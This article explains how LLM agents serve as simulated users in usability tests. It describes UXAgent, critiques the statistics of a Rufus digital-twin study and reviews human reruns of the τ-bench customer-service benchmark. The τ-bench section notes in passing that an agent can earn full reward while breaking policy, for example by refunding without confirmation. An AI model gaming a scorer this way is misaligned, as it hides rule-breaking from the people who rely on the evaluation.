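# LLM agents as simulated users in usability tests of AI systems: which measures match human participants and which do not

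## What a simulated user is and what a usability test measures

In a usability test, people try to do something with a product while researchers record what happens, and then the researchers ask them how it went. A simulated user is a language model that takes the participant's place, prompted or trained to act as a person using the system. Developers of chatbots, shopping assistants and customer-service agents have adopted simulated users because sessions with people are slow and expensive to arrange. By November 2026, simulated users were "increasingly deployed" in usability testing, according to *UXCascade* (Holter, Koh and colleagues, 2026). How well they substitute for people depends a great deal on which test result is being compared.

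### A test with people

The routine of a usability test has changed less since the 1980s than the equipment. In *SUS*, a 2013 retrospective, Brooke describes the sessions he ran in the mid-1980s at the computer company Digital Equipment. Groups of about six customers came to a laboratory near London, and one at a time they worked through set tasks on an office system while cameras filmed the person, the screen and the keyboard. Briefing, tasks and debriefing had to fit into 25 to 30 minutes. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus with remote participants. A browser extension logged their clicks and messages, and they completed a survey after each task.

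A usability test measures usability, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines in *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is the result relative to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is the extent to which users' physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

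Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use rather than a property of the product. Brooke's favourite example is the original Unix command line, with its two-letter commands. Most people would call it unusable, but it suited computer scientists working on noisy teletypes that printed ten characters a second. ISO also defines a user as a person, so strictly speaking, a session with a simulated user cannot measure usability and can only predict what a test with people would show.

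Participants have to report their own satisfaction, usually through a questionnaire. Brooke devised the System Usability Scale (SUS) for his half-hour sessions and made it freely available from 1986. Participants rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five are favourable: they would like to use the system often, it was easy to use, its functions fit together well, most people would learn it quickly, and they felt confident using it. Five are unfavourable: the system was needlessly complex, it was inconsistent, it was cumbersome, they would need technical support, and they had to learn a lot before they could start. Each favourable statement contributes its rating minus 1, and each unfavourable one contributes 5 minus its rating. Multiplying the sum by 2.5 gives a score from 0 to 100. For example, a participant who marks 4 on every favourable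 statement and 2 on every unfavourable one scores 75, while one who strongly agrees with all ten scores 50.

The average SUS score is about 68 in a collection of more than 5,000 responses that Brooke cites. The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) credits the original publication with only three of thirteen good practices in building a questionnaire and finds no test of reliability or validity in it. Later researchers tested both, and one found a correlation of .79 with a longer established questionnaire. The score does not show what is wrong with a system, and it correlates only modestly with people's task performance. So a simulated user's match with people on task completion is not evidence that its SUS answers match theirs.

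The other standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), measures workload. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s. Participants mark a position on six lines:

- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took
- temporal demand: how much time pressure they felt
- effort: how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance
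- performance: how successful they think they were
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt, as against content and relaxed

They then go through all 15 possible pairs of these factors and pick the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a participant picks a factor, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*, and with the ratings *r* on a scale of 0 to 100 the overall score is

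workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

Researchers sometimes run only part of the procedure. Sun and colleagues adapted individual statements from both questionnaires, such as the statement that the interaction was mentally demanding, and asked participants to rate their agreement from 1 to 5.

### Six kinds of measure

Together, logs and questionnaires yield quite different kinds of measures. In a hypothetical session, a customer uses an airline's chatbot to move a flight to Friday.

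| Measure | What it is | Example from the session | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural measure | A countable feature of the session | The customer sends seven messages and ends up with a changed booking | Log |
| Choice | The option the user settles on | The morning flight, although the evening one is cheaper | Log |
| Strategy | The way the user goes about the task | Putting date, budget and seat wishes into the first message | Someone's reading of the log |
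| Affective measure | A report of how the experience felt | Frustration of 2 out of 5 | Questionnaire |
| Trust | The stated attitude that the system can be depended on | Agreeing that the chatbot's answers are trustworthy | Questionnaire |
| Reliance | The act of using an answer without checking it | Paying the baggage fee the chatbot quotes without opening the airline's price list | Log, if it covers other pages |

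Task completion measures effectiveness, the number of turns roughly measures efficiency, and affective measures fall under satisfaction. The ISO definition has no separate category for choices and strategies, though anyone building a shopping assistant will care which product people choose.

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues asked participants whether they would rely on Rufus without double-checking its responses. Participants were predicting what they would do, so their answers are closer to a measure of trust. To measure reliance, a researcher has to observe whether participants check the responses.

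### Why AI systems are hard to test with people

A conventional test takes weeks to plan, recruit for and analyse. Sun and colleagues point out that makers of AI assistants can release new features weekly or even daily. The version that participants tried may therefore be gone by the time the results arrive.

The other difficulty is that conversations vary. On an ordinary website, two people who click the same button mostly see the same page. Two people with the same errand will word it differently to a chatbot and get different answers, and their sessions will diverge further from there. Even one person repeating one task may get a different conversation the second time. The usual measures become less meaningful, because two users may reach the same result by such different routes that nobody can say whose experience was better. Opinions also change during a session. A user who wanted speed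 at first, for example, may want detail later. Because of this variation, a test needs more participants to detect the same difference between two versions, and there is less time to find them.

A simulated user needs no recruiting and can repeat a test after every change to the product, which explains most of its appeal.

### How a simulated user works

The parts of a simulated user are easy to see in UXAgent, a system from researchers at Northeastern University, Amazon and the University of Notre Dame. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *UXAGENT* as a way to rehearse a study before running it with people. A longer paper of the same name, *UXAGENT* (2025), describes the system in detail.

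A simulated user starts with a persona, a description of a person (age, habits, preferences, goals) that the model is given to play. The researcher supplies one example persona and a target demographic mix, such as 10% on low incomes. The system draws demographic attributes to fit the mix and has a language model write a full description around them. Each request includes a randomly chosen earlier persona as the example, so that the descriptions don't all resemble the first one. A persona based on one real participant's data is called a digital twin, and researchers can compare it directly with that participant. Sun and colleagues used UXAgent with digital twins in their Rufus study.

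To give the simulated user a page it can read, UXAgent opens the real website in Chrome, strips out the styling and script code, and keeps the text, links, buttons and form fields. It gives every clickable element a name that shows its place on the page, such as product.add_to_cart, and can turn a bare "4.2" into "Rating: 4.2 out of 5 stars". This simplification also removes pictures and layout, which is a serious loss for a usability test because a person may overlook a pale button at the bottom of a long page, while the model receives it in the same list as every other button.

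A perception step describes each part of the simplified page, such as a product card or a banner, from top to bottom in a sentence or so of plain language. A planning step writes or revises a short plan for the persona's goal, then gives the next move and a reason for it. If the goal is to buy a jacket, the plan might be to search, filter by price, compare two candidates and buy one. An action step turns the next move into one of six commands: click, type, type and submit, clear a field, go back, or end the session. The system executes the command in the browser, the page changes, and the cycle starts again. There is no command for scrolling or hovering with the mouse.

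The cycles hang together through the memory stream, a time-stamped list of everything the simulated user has observed, planned, done and thought. The list soon grows too long to hand to the model whole, so the system retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

score = (importance × w_imp + relevance × w_rel + recency × w_rec) × w_type

Importance is a language model's rating of how closely an entry bears on the original goal. A jacket's price, for example, should rate higher than an advertisement. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the present situation, which the system computes as the cosine of the angle between their vector representations. Recency decays exponentially with the entry's age and equals e^(−k(t₀ − t)), where t is the time of the entry, t₀ is the current time and k is 1. The weights *w* set how much each component counts, and w_type adjusts for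 the kind of memory.

The agent perceives, plans and acts in a fast loop. A slow loop runs alongside it, with one module that condenses recent memories into general conclusions and another that generates stray thoughts in character, to imitate mind-wandering. Both modules write to the memory stream, so the fast loop can use their output a few steps later. The fast loop gives more weight to recent memories, and the slow loop to relevant ones. Splitting the work this way cuts the time per step to about 8 seconds, from roughly 15 in an earlier design that reasons at length before each action.

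A session ends when the simulated user makes a purchase or closes the browser. The researcher can then load the simulated user's persona and memories into a chat window, interview it about what it did, and have it fill in a questionnaire such as the System Usability Scale (SUS).

In the main trial, 60 personas received the same instruction, "buy a jacket", on a copy of a shopping site built for research. Forty-five made a purchase, average spending was $57.50, and the average session took 9.26 steps, which at 8 seconds each is a little over a minute. Lu and colleagues report that spending rose with the persona's income. The averages for their five income groups, from poorest to richest, were $28.41, $15.99, $54.85, $41.03 and $75.34, so the richest group spent the most, but spending fell at two of the four increases in income. Neither paper compares any of these numbers with real shoppers,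 and a plausible pattern is weak evidence that people would produce the same one. The five UX researchers who examined the sessions rated them more helpful than realistic. Lu and colleagues also observe that web agents built to complete tasks take the shortest path to a purchase, whereas people wander.

### Two jobs: interactor and evaluator

A simulated user can have two roles in a usability test. As an interactor, it produces the user's side of the session, including the messages, the clicks, and the decision to buy or give up. As an evaluator, it rates the session afterwards. Sun and colleagues combined the roles by having each digital twin do the shopping task and then answer the same survey as its human counterpart. A developer can also use either role alone, by having a model rate transcripts of sessions with real people or by running simulated sessions only for their logs.

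When a simulated user both talks to the assistant and rates it, a mismatch with the person's ratings is hard to interpret because the two have rated different conversations. Suppose the person gives the assistant 5 out of 5 and their simulated twin gives it 3. The twin may have had a worse conversation, or it may have rated an equally good one more harshly. Having the model rate the person's own transcript would separate the two explanations.

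According to the NASA-TLX instructions for participants, each person experiences workload individually and there are no effective "rulers" for it, so the researcher has to ask. A human participant answers from their experience of the session, while the LLM evaluator has to infer from a written record what someone like the persona would report.

### Four things that "matching people" can mean

A claim that simulated users reproduce a measure can mean any of four things: the same average, the same spread of answers, the same answer for each individual, or the same ranking of designs. Suppose four people rate their satisfaction with chatbot A from 1 to 5, and three models each simulate a digital twin of each person. The people and their twins also rate chatbot B, but only the average ratings for B are shown. The numbers are invented.

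| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Model X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Model Y | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Model Z | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Model X matches the average human rating of both chatbots and ranks B above A, as people do. But it gives A the same rating for every user, so its ratings don't show a developer that A fails Ana and Ben. Model Y exactly matches the average and spread of human ratings for A, but it gives low ratings for the users who rated A high and high ratings for those who rated it low. It also ranks A above B. Model Z's ratings are far too high, but it still ranks B above A.

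If every simulated user gives the same answers about both designs as the person it models, the averages, spreads and ranking of the designs will match too. But a match on those group measures doesn't guarantee that individual answers match. Wang and Siu (2026) found an example of this in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*. They interviewed knowledge workers about how they work, built a simulated user from each interview, and compared both groups' ratings of ideas for new AI products. They describe the simulated users as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise", meaning that their answers as a group were spread like the participants', but they failed to reproduce the particular people they were based on.

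The kind of agreement needed depends on the decision. A team can use Model Z to choose between two designs, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out, but not to promise a certain level of satisfaction.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out across tasks. Suppose a customer-service agent succeeds on 60% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones with people, but on 70% and 30% with simulated users. With equal numbers of easy and hard requests, the overall success rate is 50% in both cases, even though the simulation is off by 10 points in each group. Calibration error captures these differences by averaging, across groups of tasks, the size of the gap between a system's success rates with simulated users and with people. In this example, it is 10 points.

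### The human baseline

None of these comparisons has a fixed passing score, because people do not agree perfectly with each other. The NASA-TLX instructions mention that earlier studies found "every conceivable pattern of values" in what people count as workload. The human baseline is how closely people agree with other people, or with themselves on a second occasion, and it is the most agreement we can fairly expect from a simulated user.

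If shoppers repeat a task two weeks later and 40% pick the same product again, a digital twin that picks its person's original product 30% of the time does so three-quarters as often as the shoppers themselves. If 90% of the shoppers had repeated their choice, the same 30% would be a poor result. People who remember their first answer when they repeat the task will look more consistent than they are.

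A simpler check works for group results, which is to split the human participants at random into two halves and measure the gap between the halves' averages. A simulated average that differs from the human average by no more than that gap does as well as a second sample of people would. Averages become stable with few participants, at least for the SUS, where Brooke cites a finding that 8 to 12 users are enough for a reliable result. Individual answers don't gain this stability from averaging, so the ceiling on how well digital twins can match them may be much lower.

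Other participants' answers also set a minimum accuracy that a digital twin should beat. If Ben's answers predict Ana's better than her own twin does, the detail in her persona has not helped. Collecting a baseline costs money because researchers have to bring participants back or recruit enough of them to split into groups. Without one, they can't tell whether a twin that matches its person 30% of the time is a bad simulation or the person is just hard to predict.

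## Forty shoppers and their simulated counterparts using Amazon's Rufus

In their 2025 study of Rufus, Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to 40 shoppers and a digital twin of each. They concluded that the twins matched people on structural measures such as task completion and number of turns, but chose different products, took different routes and gave different feedback. The evidence for these differences is fairly strong, but the evidence for the matches is weak. The study was too small to show that the turn counts agree closely, and every shopper bought something, so even a twin that always bought would have matched its shopper's decision to buy.

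### The shoppers and their twins

Rufus was a chat assistant inside Amazon's app and website. Customers could type a request, click a product it recommended, or click one of the related questions it suggested. Sun and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, and analysed the 40 who finished everything. They all lived in the United States and were between 21 and 59 years old.

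Participants first spent 15 minutes on a survey about their background, shopping habits and personality, and described themselves and a typical day in their own words. Each then did two shopping tasks with Rufus, one utilitarian (a practical purchase) and one hedonic (a purchase more about taste and enjoyment). One group looked for a monitor and a wedding outfit, the other for a chair and a hiking jacket. Each task had a budget and requirements, such as the highest possible monitor resolution for $400 or an outfit for a green-themed summer wedding for $200. Nobody paid, so a purchase here means adding a product to the cart.

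The browser extension logged the sessions and showed participants a pop-up question about why they had typed to Rufus or clicked one of its suggestions. After each task, participants answered survey questions about Rufus and the product they had picked.

Sun and colleagues then created a twin of each participant and had it use Rufus through UXAgent. The twins ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the temperature (which controls how random the output is) set low, at 0.2. Each participant and each twin did two tasks, for 80 human sessions and 80 simulated ones.

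| Measure | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Turns (messages to Rufus) per session | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Sessions ending in a purchase | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Characters in all messages | 120 | 218 |
| Recommended products clicked per session | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Related questions clicked per session | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Clicks of any kind per session | 11.7 | 5.6 |
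| Choices that duplicate another choice in the same group | 23% | 45% |
| Satisfaction with the product, from 1 to 5 | 4.5 | 3.97 |

### Turns: no significant difference, but no proof of a match

The twins averaged 0.2 more turns than the people, a difference that was not significant in a t-test. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the twins reproduce the pace of human sessions. But a nonsignificant result means only that the data don't rule out a difference of zero, and a small or noisy study often can't rule that out even when the real difference is large. With five sessions on each side and the same spread, the twins could have averaged 3.5 turns and the test would still have found no significant difference.

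It is more useful to look at the whole range of differences that fit the data. The standard deviation, which measures how far sessions typically fall from the average, was 1.2 turns for people and 1.3 for twins. With 80 sessions on each side:

standard error = √(1.2²/80 + 1.3²/80) ≈ 0.20

95% interval for the difference ≈ 0.2 ± 0.4, or −0.2 to +0.6

So the data are compatible with twins sending anywhere from 10% fewer to 30% more messages than people. This calculation treats all the sessions as unrelated, although each person did two tasks and each person's session is matched with a twin's. A paired analysis of the raw data could give a somewhat narrower or wider interval.

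To show that two averages match, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, explain the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests. The researcher decides in advance on a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for the intended use. The averages count as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely within that margin. For the turn counts, this interval runs from about −0.13 to +0.53, so the twins pass with a margin of one turn but narrowly fail with a margin of half a turn.

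Sun and colleagues set no margin, and the right one isn't obvious. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which is about language models that label data alongside people, bases the margin on how much the people vary. A margin of half the standard deviation of the human turn counts would be 0.6, and the twins would pass. But that is generous when most people send only one or two messages. People averaged 2.1 turns on the hedonic tasks and 1.8 on the utilitarian ones, a difference of just 0.3. A team that needs turn counts accurate enough to tell those tasks apart would need a margin below 0.3, which the twins fail.

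Passing an equivalence test can mean little if a crude guess would also pass. Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 156 effects in published survey experiments. The predictions passed an equivalence test for 58 of the effects, but predicting no effect every time also passed for 42 of those 58.

The turn counts are also easy to guess. A rule that every shopper sends exactly two messages is off by 0.1 on average, with a 90% interval from about −0.12 to +0.32, so it stays within the half-turn margin that the twins fail to meet. However, two is an easy number to pick after seeing the human average. The twins also do better than the rule at matching variation, since their sessions varied about as much as people's did. Sun and colleagues do not report whether the people who sent more messages had twins who also sent more.

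### Purchases: a ceiling effect

Sun and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, for how well the twins matched the people on whether to buy. F1 combines precision, the share of the twins' purchases where the person also bought something, with recall, the share of the people's purchases where the twin also bought something.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is 1 because every person bought something in every session. The twins bought something in 76 of 80 sessions, so recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.97. The published 0.9 would make sense if it covered only the 40 hedonic sessions, where the instructions left the decision open, and if all four refusals happened there. Recall would then be 36/40 and F1 would be 0.947. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues write that every twin session ended with a product in the cart, which would make F1 exactly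 1.

Whichever count is right, a program that always buys would score a perfect 1 without any model of the shopper. This is a ceiling effect, in which all the participants reach the top of a scale, so the scale cannot separate a good simulation from a crude one. The measure could show little more than whether the twins were able to operate the website. They were, which is useful to know, but the measure does not test whether a twin can predict when its person would leave without buying.

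The study's design made the ceiling likely, because participants were paid to complete a shopping task and filling the cart cost them nothing. On an ordinary visit, many people leave without buying, and sellers care how many do. Amazon advertises that customers who use the assistant while shopping are over 60% more likely to buy something on that trip. A test of whether twins can predict such a figure would need some human shoppers who decide against buying.

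A harder test would have been whether the chosen product met the task's requirements. Sun and colleagues say they coded this for the human sessions, but they do not give separate success rates for people and twins.

### First messages

Sun and colleagues describe the opening messages as alike, with both people and twins typically naming the product and the budget. They measured how close each pair of messages was in meaning by calculating the cosine between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the messages have little in common. The average was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so pairs ranged from nearly identical in meaning to barely related.

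It is hard to say whether a similarity of 0.49 is high, because each person and their twin worked from the same written instructions, which included the product and the budget. Two strangers with the same instructions would also write similar messages. Sun and colleagues do not report whether a twin's opening message is closer to its own person's than to those of other people doing the same task, so there is no evidence that the personas contributed to the similarity.

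There is also some doubt about how people opened their conversations. *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026), an account of Prolific's interview with Dakuo Wang of Northeastern University, one of the researchers, reports that people began with long, vague questions that often didn't make the product category clear. That is hard to reconcile with openings that typically stated both product and budget.

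People's first messages were nearly twice as long as the twins', but the twins wrote far more over the whole session. Assuming about six characters per word, the first message made up about three-quarters of what a person typed and about a fifth of what a twin typed. People put most of their request into the first message, while the twins opened with something like a search query and wrote at length afterwards. A developer who looked only at the number of turns would miss this difference.

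### Clicks and routes

The twins clicked significantly more of the products that Rufus recommended, and six times as many of its related questions. People clicked an average of 0.13 related questions per session, or about ten in all 80 sessions, so most of them ignored the feature. The standard deviation of 0.7 implies that a few sessions accounted for most of those clicks. A team relying on the twins would have concluded that the feature was fairly popular.

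In Sun and colleagues' data, people made about twice as many clicks in total per session as their twins did (11.7 against 5.6, a gap more than eight times its standard error), and they typed into the page more often (4.8 times against 3.5). These counts are evidence against the paper's inference that twins explore broadly, while people narrow their options quickly and go straight for what they want. Only about one in ten of people's clicks was on a product that Rufus recommended, so people may have explored at least as much as the twins, but elsewhere on Amazon's pages.

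Bhatia reports that people misclicked, looked at products outside their budget and opened items they had no intention of buying, while their simulated twins did none of these things. Wang attributes the difference to current agents being too obedient.

The pop-ups may also have distorted the comparison. People who clicked a recommended product or a related question had to explain the choice, so some probably learned to click less. The twins weren't interrupted this way. The pop-ups can't explain why people clicked more overall, but they could explain part of the difference in how people and twins used Rufus's suggestions.

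The click counts also complicate the conclusion that twins match people on structural measures. Clicks are as countable as turns, but the twins' click counts were far from people's.

To compare whole routes, Sun and colleagues turned each session into a sequence of actions and calculated the edit distance between the person's sequence and the twin's. Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Take this invented pair:

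- Person: ask Rufus, click product, read reviews, add to cart
- Twin: ask Rufus, click related question, ask follow-up, click product, click product, add to cart

Three edits turn the person's route into the twin's: inserting "click related question", inserting "ask follow-up", and replacing "read reviews" with a second "click product". A common way to normalise the distance is to divide it by the length of the longer sequence, so 0 means identical routes and 1 means routes with nothing in common. Here the normalised distance is 3/6 = 0.5, and the similarity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

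The real pairs had an average normalised distance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.11, so turning one route into the other would mean changing nearly nine-tenths of the steps. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that the twins' "action patterns aligned with humans", which fits the number of turns but not this result.

The 0.11 is weaker evidence against the twins than it looks, because part of the distance comes from the difference in length alone. People averaged 27.3 logged events and twins 10.3. If the sequences included every logged event, a typical pair would need at least 17 insertions, and the normalised distance could not fall below about 0.62. The human events probably include scrolling, which the twins had no command for. Two people shopping for the same jacket would also take different routes, and without knowing the distance between them, we can't tell how much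 of the 0.89 is a failure of simulation.

### Product choices

A person and their twin chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases, or one of 80 pairs of sessions. (Sun and colleagues give 2% in their discussion.) An exact match is a strict criterion, however. One participant picked a 4K monitor from LG and their twin picked a 4K monitor from MSI, which may have been a reasonable substitute. Comparing price, brand and main features would show whether the twins' choices at least reflected the participants' tastes.

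Having people repeat the task would give a human baseline for this measure. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes research on digital twins that collected such a baseline. In one case, participants answered the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, twice, two weeks apart. Twins built from interviews reproduced the first answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves. In another case, which used experiments from behavioural economics, the figure was 88%.

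Sun and colleagues had people do each task only once, so their study has no such baseline. People would probably repeat their choice much less often when picking from thousands of monitors than when picking from a handful of survey answers. The 1.3% also rests on one match, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%.

The data allow a rough estimate of how often two people choose the same product. Among the human choices, 23% were duplicates, or about 18 of the 80. If 20 people did each task and the duplicates came in twos, then nine of the 760 possible pairs of people with the same task matched, or 1.2%. The rate would be higher if several people chose the same popular product. So a twin seems to predict its person's choice about as well as a random stranger would, or perhaps less well. There is no sign that the detail in the persona helped.

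Personalisation may have reduced the number of matches. Amazon says the assistant uses each customer's shopping history to tailor its suggestions. If it already did this in 2025, participants logged in to their own accounts would have seen different recommendations from their simulated counterparts. Stock and prices also change between sessions, so some pairs may not have been choosing from the same products.

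The duplicates are easier to interpret because they require no pairing. 45% of the twins' choices were duplicates, about twice the human rate, although Sun and colleagues call the difference slight. Individually, the twins looked at more of Rufus's recommendations than people did, but as a group they chose a narrower range of products. A retailer using them to forecast demand would overestimate sales of the most popular items and underestimate the variety customers want.

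### Ratings and comments

People were more satisfied with the products they had picked, with an average rating of 4.5 against 3.97 for the twins. The difference is statistically significant (95% interval about 0.3 to 0.8 points). People's ratings also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.91 compared with 0.59 for the twins. On a scale that stops at 5, an average of 4.5 with that much spread means that many people gave top marks and a few gave low ones. The twins' ratings mostly stayed close to 4, so a developer could learn little from them about the few customers who were very unhappy.

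In all but one pair, the person and the twin rated different products, so the twins' lower average doesn't show that they rated more harshly.

The differences were not significant on most of the other questions, including those about trust, helpfulness, enjoyment and whether Rufus's answers were coherent. As with the turns, this does not show that the ratings match. The trust result is also narrow because the printed survey has only two statements about trust, one on trusting the assistant's responses and one on worrying that it might manipulate the shopper with sponsored recommendations. The description of the method includes a third statement, about relying on Rufus without double-checking, but it is not in the printed survey.

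Sun and colleagues are not consistent in how they report these findings:

| Subject | Detailed results | Elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the product | People higher | Twins "systematically overestimated satisfaction" (conclusion) |
| Trust | No significant difference | People higher (conclusion) |
| Helpfulness | No significant difference | Twins overestimated it (conclusion) |
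| Preference for Rufus over ordinary search | People higher | Twins higher (heading of the same passage) |

On average, the twins gave lower satisfaction ratings than people did. For trust and helpfulness, the test results deserve more weight than the summary in the conclusion because they are more specific. The conclusion may reflect the written comments, in which the twins were much more positive about the assistant than people were.

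The paper is inconsistent about whether people or their twins more strongly preferred Rufus to ordinary search. The text reports a significant difference, with people more in favour, and repeats that the twins underrated Rufus's advantage, but the heading above it has the twins more in favour. The comments fit the heading, because many twins praised Rufus as more efficient than manual search, while some people missed being able to see many products at once. It would be unwise to cite this result in either direction until someone checks the ratings.

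The comments contain the most useful feedback for a product team, and almost all of the criticism came from human participants. Many participants liked Rufus, and one compared it to having a personal shopper. But one was frustrated that it "got my gender wrong" and first showed men's clothing, and another complained that it had treated them as a woman while they searched for a wedding outfit. Some worried about manipulation or said they would use such assistants only if the recommendations became more transparent.

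The twins described the recommendations as curated and well organised. They rarely mentioned anything negative, and when asked about the future they mostly predicted that they would use AI assistants more. In the abstract, Sun and colleagues describe the design feedback from people and twins as similar. The praise was similar, but a team that read only the twins' comments would not have learned that Rufus was getting shoppers' gender wrong.

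### Personas built from the same sessions

Sun and colleagues built the twins' personas from the opening survey, the participants' interaction logs, and their feedback after the tasks. They inferred traits from the participants' behavior, such as a focus on price, loyalty to brands, or a habit of asking clarifying questions. The twins then repeated the same tasks, so their personas already included information about how the participants had done them. Developers normally can't give simulated users this advantage.

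Suppose a participant asks Rufus two clarifying questions about jackets. Her persona then describes a shopper who likes to ask clarifying questions, and her twin also asks two. The turn counts match, but only because the persona already partly described her behavior. Similarly, a persona that reflects a participant's feedback makes it easier for the twin to match that person's survey ratings. A team testing a feature that nobody has used yet has no such logs or feedback to put into its personas.

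The study could have avoided this problem without recruiting more participants. Every participant did two tasks, so the researchers could have built each persona from the survey and the first session, then tested the twin on the second.

This flaw weakens the evidence for the matches but strengthens the evidence for the differences, because the twins differed from the participants even with personas that drew on the participants' own behaviour and opinions. The twins chose the same product as their human counterparts once in 80 attempts, clicked half as often and left out nearly all of the participants' complaints. Twins built from a survey alone would probably have done no better.

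The choice of model may also have made the conversations go more smoothly. The twins ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Amazon lists Claude Sonnet among the models that power Rufus. Amazon's description dates from after the study, so Rufus may not have used Claude in the sessions with the twins. If it did, Claude models generated both the twins' messages and at least part of Rufus's side of the conversation, and the twins may have followed the answers more easily than a person would.

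### Repeating the study

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one assistant, four tasks and one model, and they call for replications with others. An exact repeat is no longer practical. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own platforms in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Its most recent models allow only the default temperature, so new twins running on them could not use the original setting of 0.2. In May 2026 Amazon folded Rufus into a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Bhatia's April 2026 article still gives the original figures for the similarity of messages, routes and product choices.

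A team that uses twins today would therefore be applying the 2025 results to a different model and a different assistant. Hullman and colleagues argue that agreement between simulated and real participants in one setting gives no statistical guarantee of agreement in a related one. The newer models may be better at playing shoppers, or they may be even more efficient and obedient. To find out, the team would have to run some sessions with people on the new assistant and have some of them come back to repeat their tasks.

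## Real people in place of simulated customers in a customer-service benchmark

Every human shopper in the Rufus study bought something, so the study could not show whether simulated users succeed and fail on the same tasks as people. Customer-service agents fail often enough on τ-bench to make that comparison possible. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles retail and airline requests from a customer normally played by a language model. In 2026, two research groups reran τ-bench with people as the customers. In both studies the agent did worse overall with people than with simulated customers, although in one study the two kinds of conversation were about equally long. It is unclear how much worse the agent would do with real customers, because the participants were acting out written instructions and some of the failures were their own mistakes.

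### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark, *τ-bench*, at the AI company Sierra. The agent receives tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders, plus a policy document. The retail policy, for example, allows an exchange only after delivery and only once per order.

The customer receives instructions that the agent never sees. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear how much each would save. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". A language model, originally GPT-4, plays her and ends the conversation when it determines that the matter is closed.

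A program then scores the session:

reward = action score × output score

The action score is 1 if the final database matches the one specified in the task. The output score is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, which for Mei Davis are 54.04 and 41.64. If either score is 0, the reward is 0. The success rate is the share of sessions with a reward of 1. In 2024, an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of the 115 retail tasks and 35% of the 50 airline tasks.

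This scoring needs instructions that permit only one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore repeatedly ran each task with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and a simulated customer, rewording the instructions until they saw no ambiguity left. This shows that language models read the instructions consistently, but Yao and colleagues describe no such trial with human customers.

*τ-bench* acknowledges weaknesses in its scoring and its simulated customer. An agent can earn the reward while breaking policy, for instance by issuing a refund without asking for confirmation. In one session, the simulated customer approved a lamp without checking that it had the features she wanted. A successor paper, *τ²-Bench* (2025), checked simulated customers' messages by hand and found far fewer errors in its new telecom tasks than in the retail and airline tasks, because the telecom tasks leave the customer less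 freedom.

Both 2026 studies kept the agent, the tasks and the scoring fixed and put people in the customer's place.

### Similar conversations that fail differently

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in a ninth. Each participant did four retail tasks, drawn from a pool of 18, with an agent running on GPT-4o. GPT-4o also played the simulated customer. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that neither people nor models would act out a personality. They asked participants to behave naturally and not to invent facts.

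| | Simulated customer | People (range over the nine groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per session | 16.2 | 14.3 to 16.3 |
| Words per customer turn | 13.4 | 11.2 to 14.8 |
| Agent actions per session | 7.9 | 7.0 to 8.0 |
| Customer turns with a question | 18.8% | 4.3% to 14.5% |
| Customer turns with a polite phrase | 39.2% | 15.6% to 24.0% |

On the first three measures, the simulated customer fell within the range of the human groups. Seshadri and colleagues ran no equivalence test, but few developers would care about a difference of about one turn in fifteen. The simulated customer asked questions about twice as often as people did, and was polite about twice as often.

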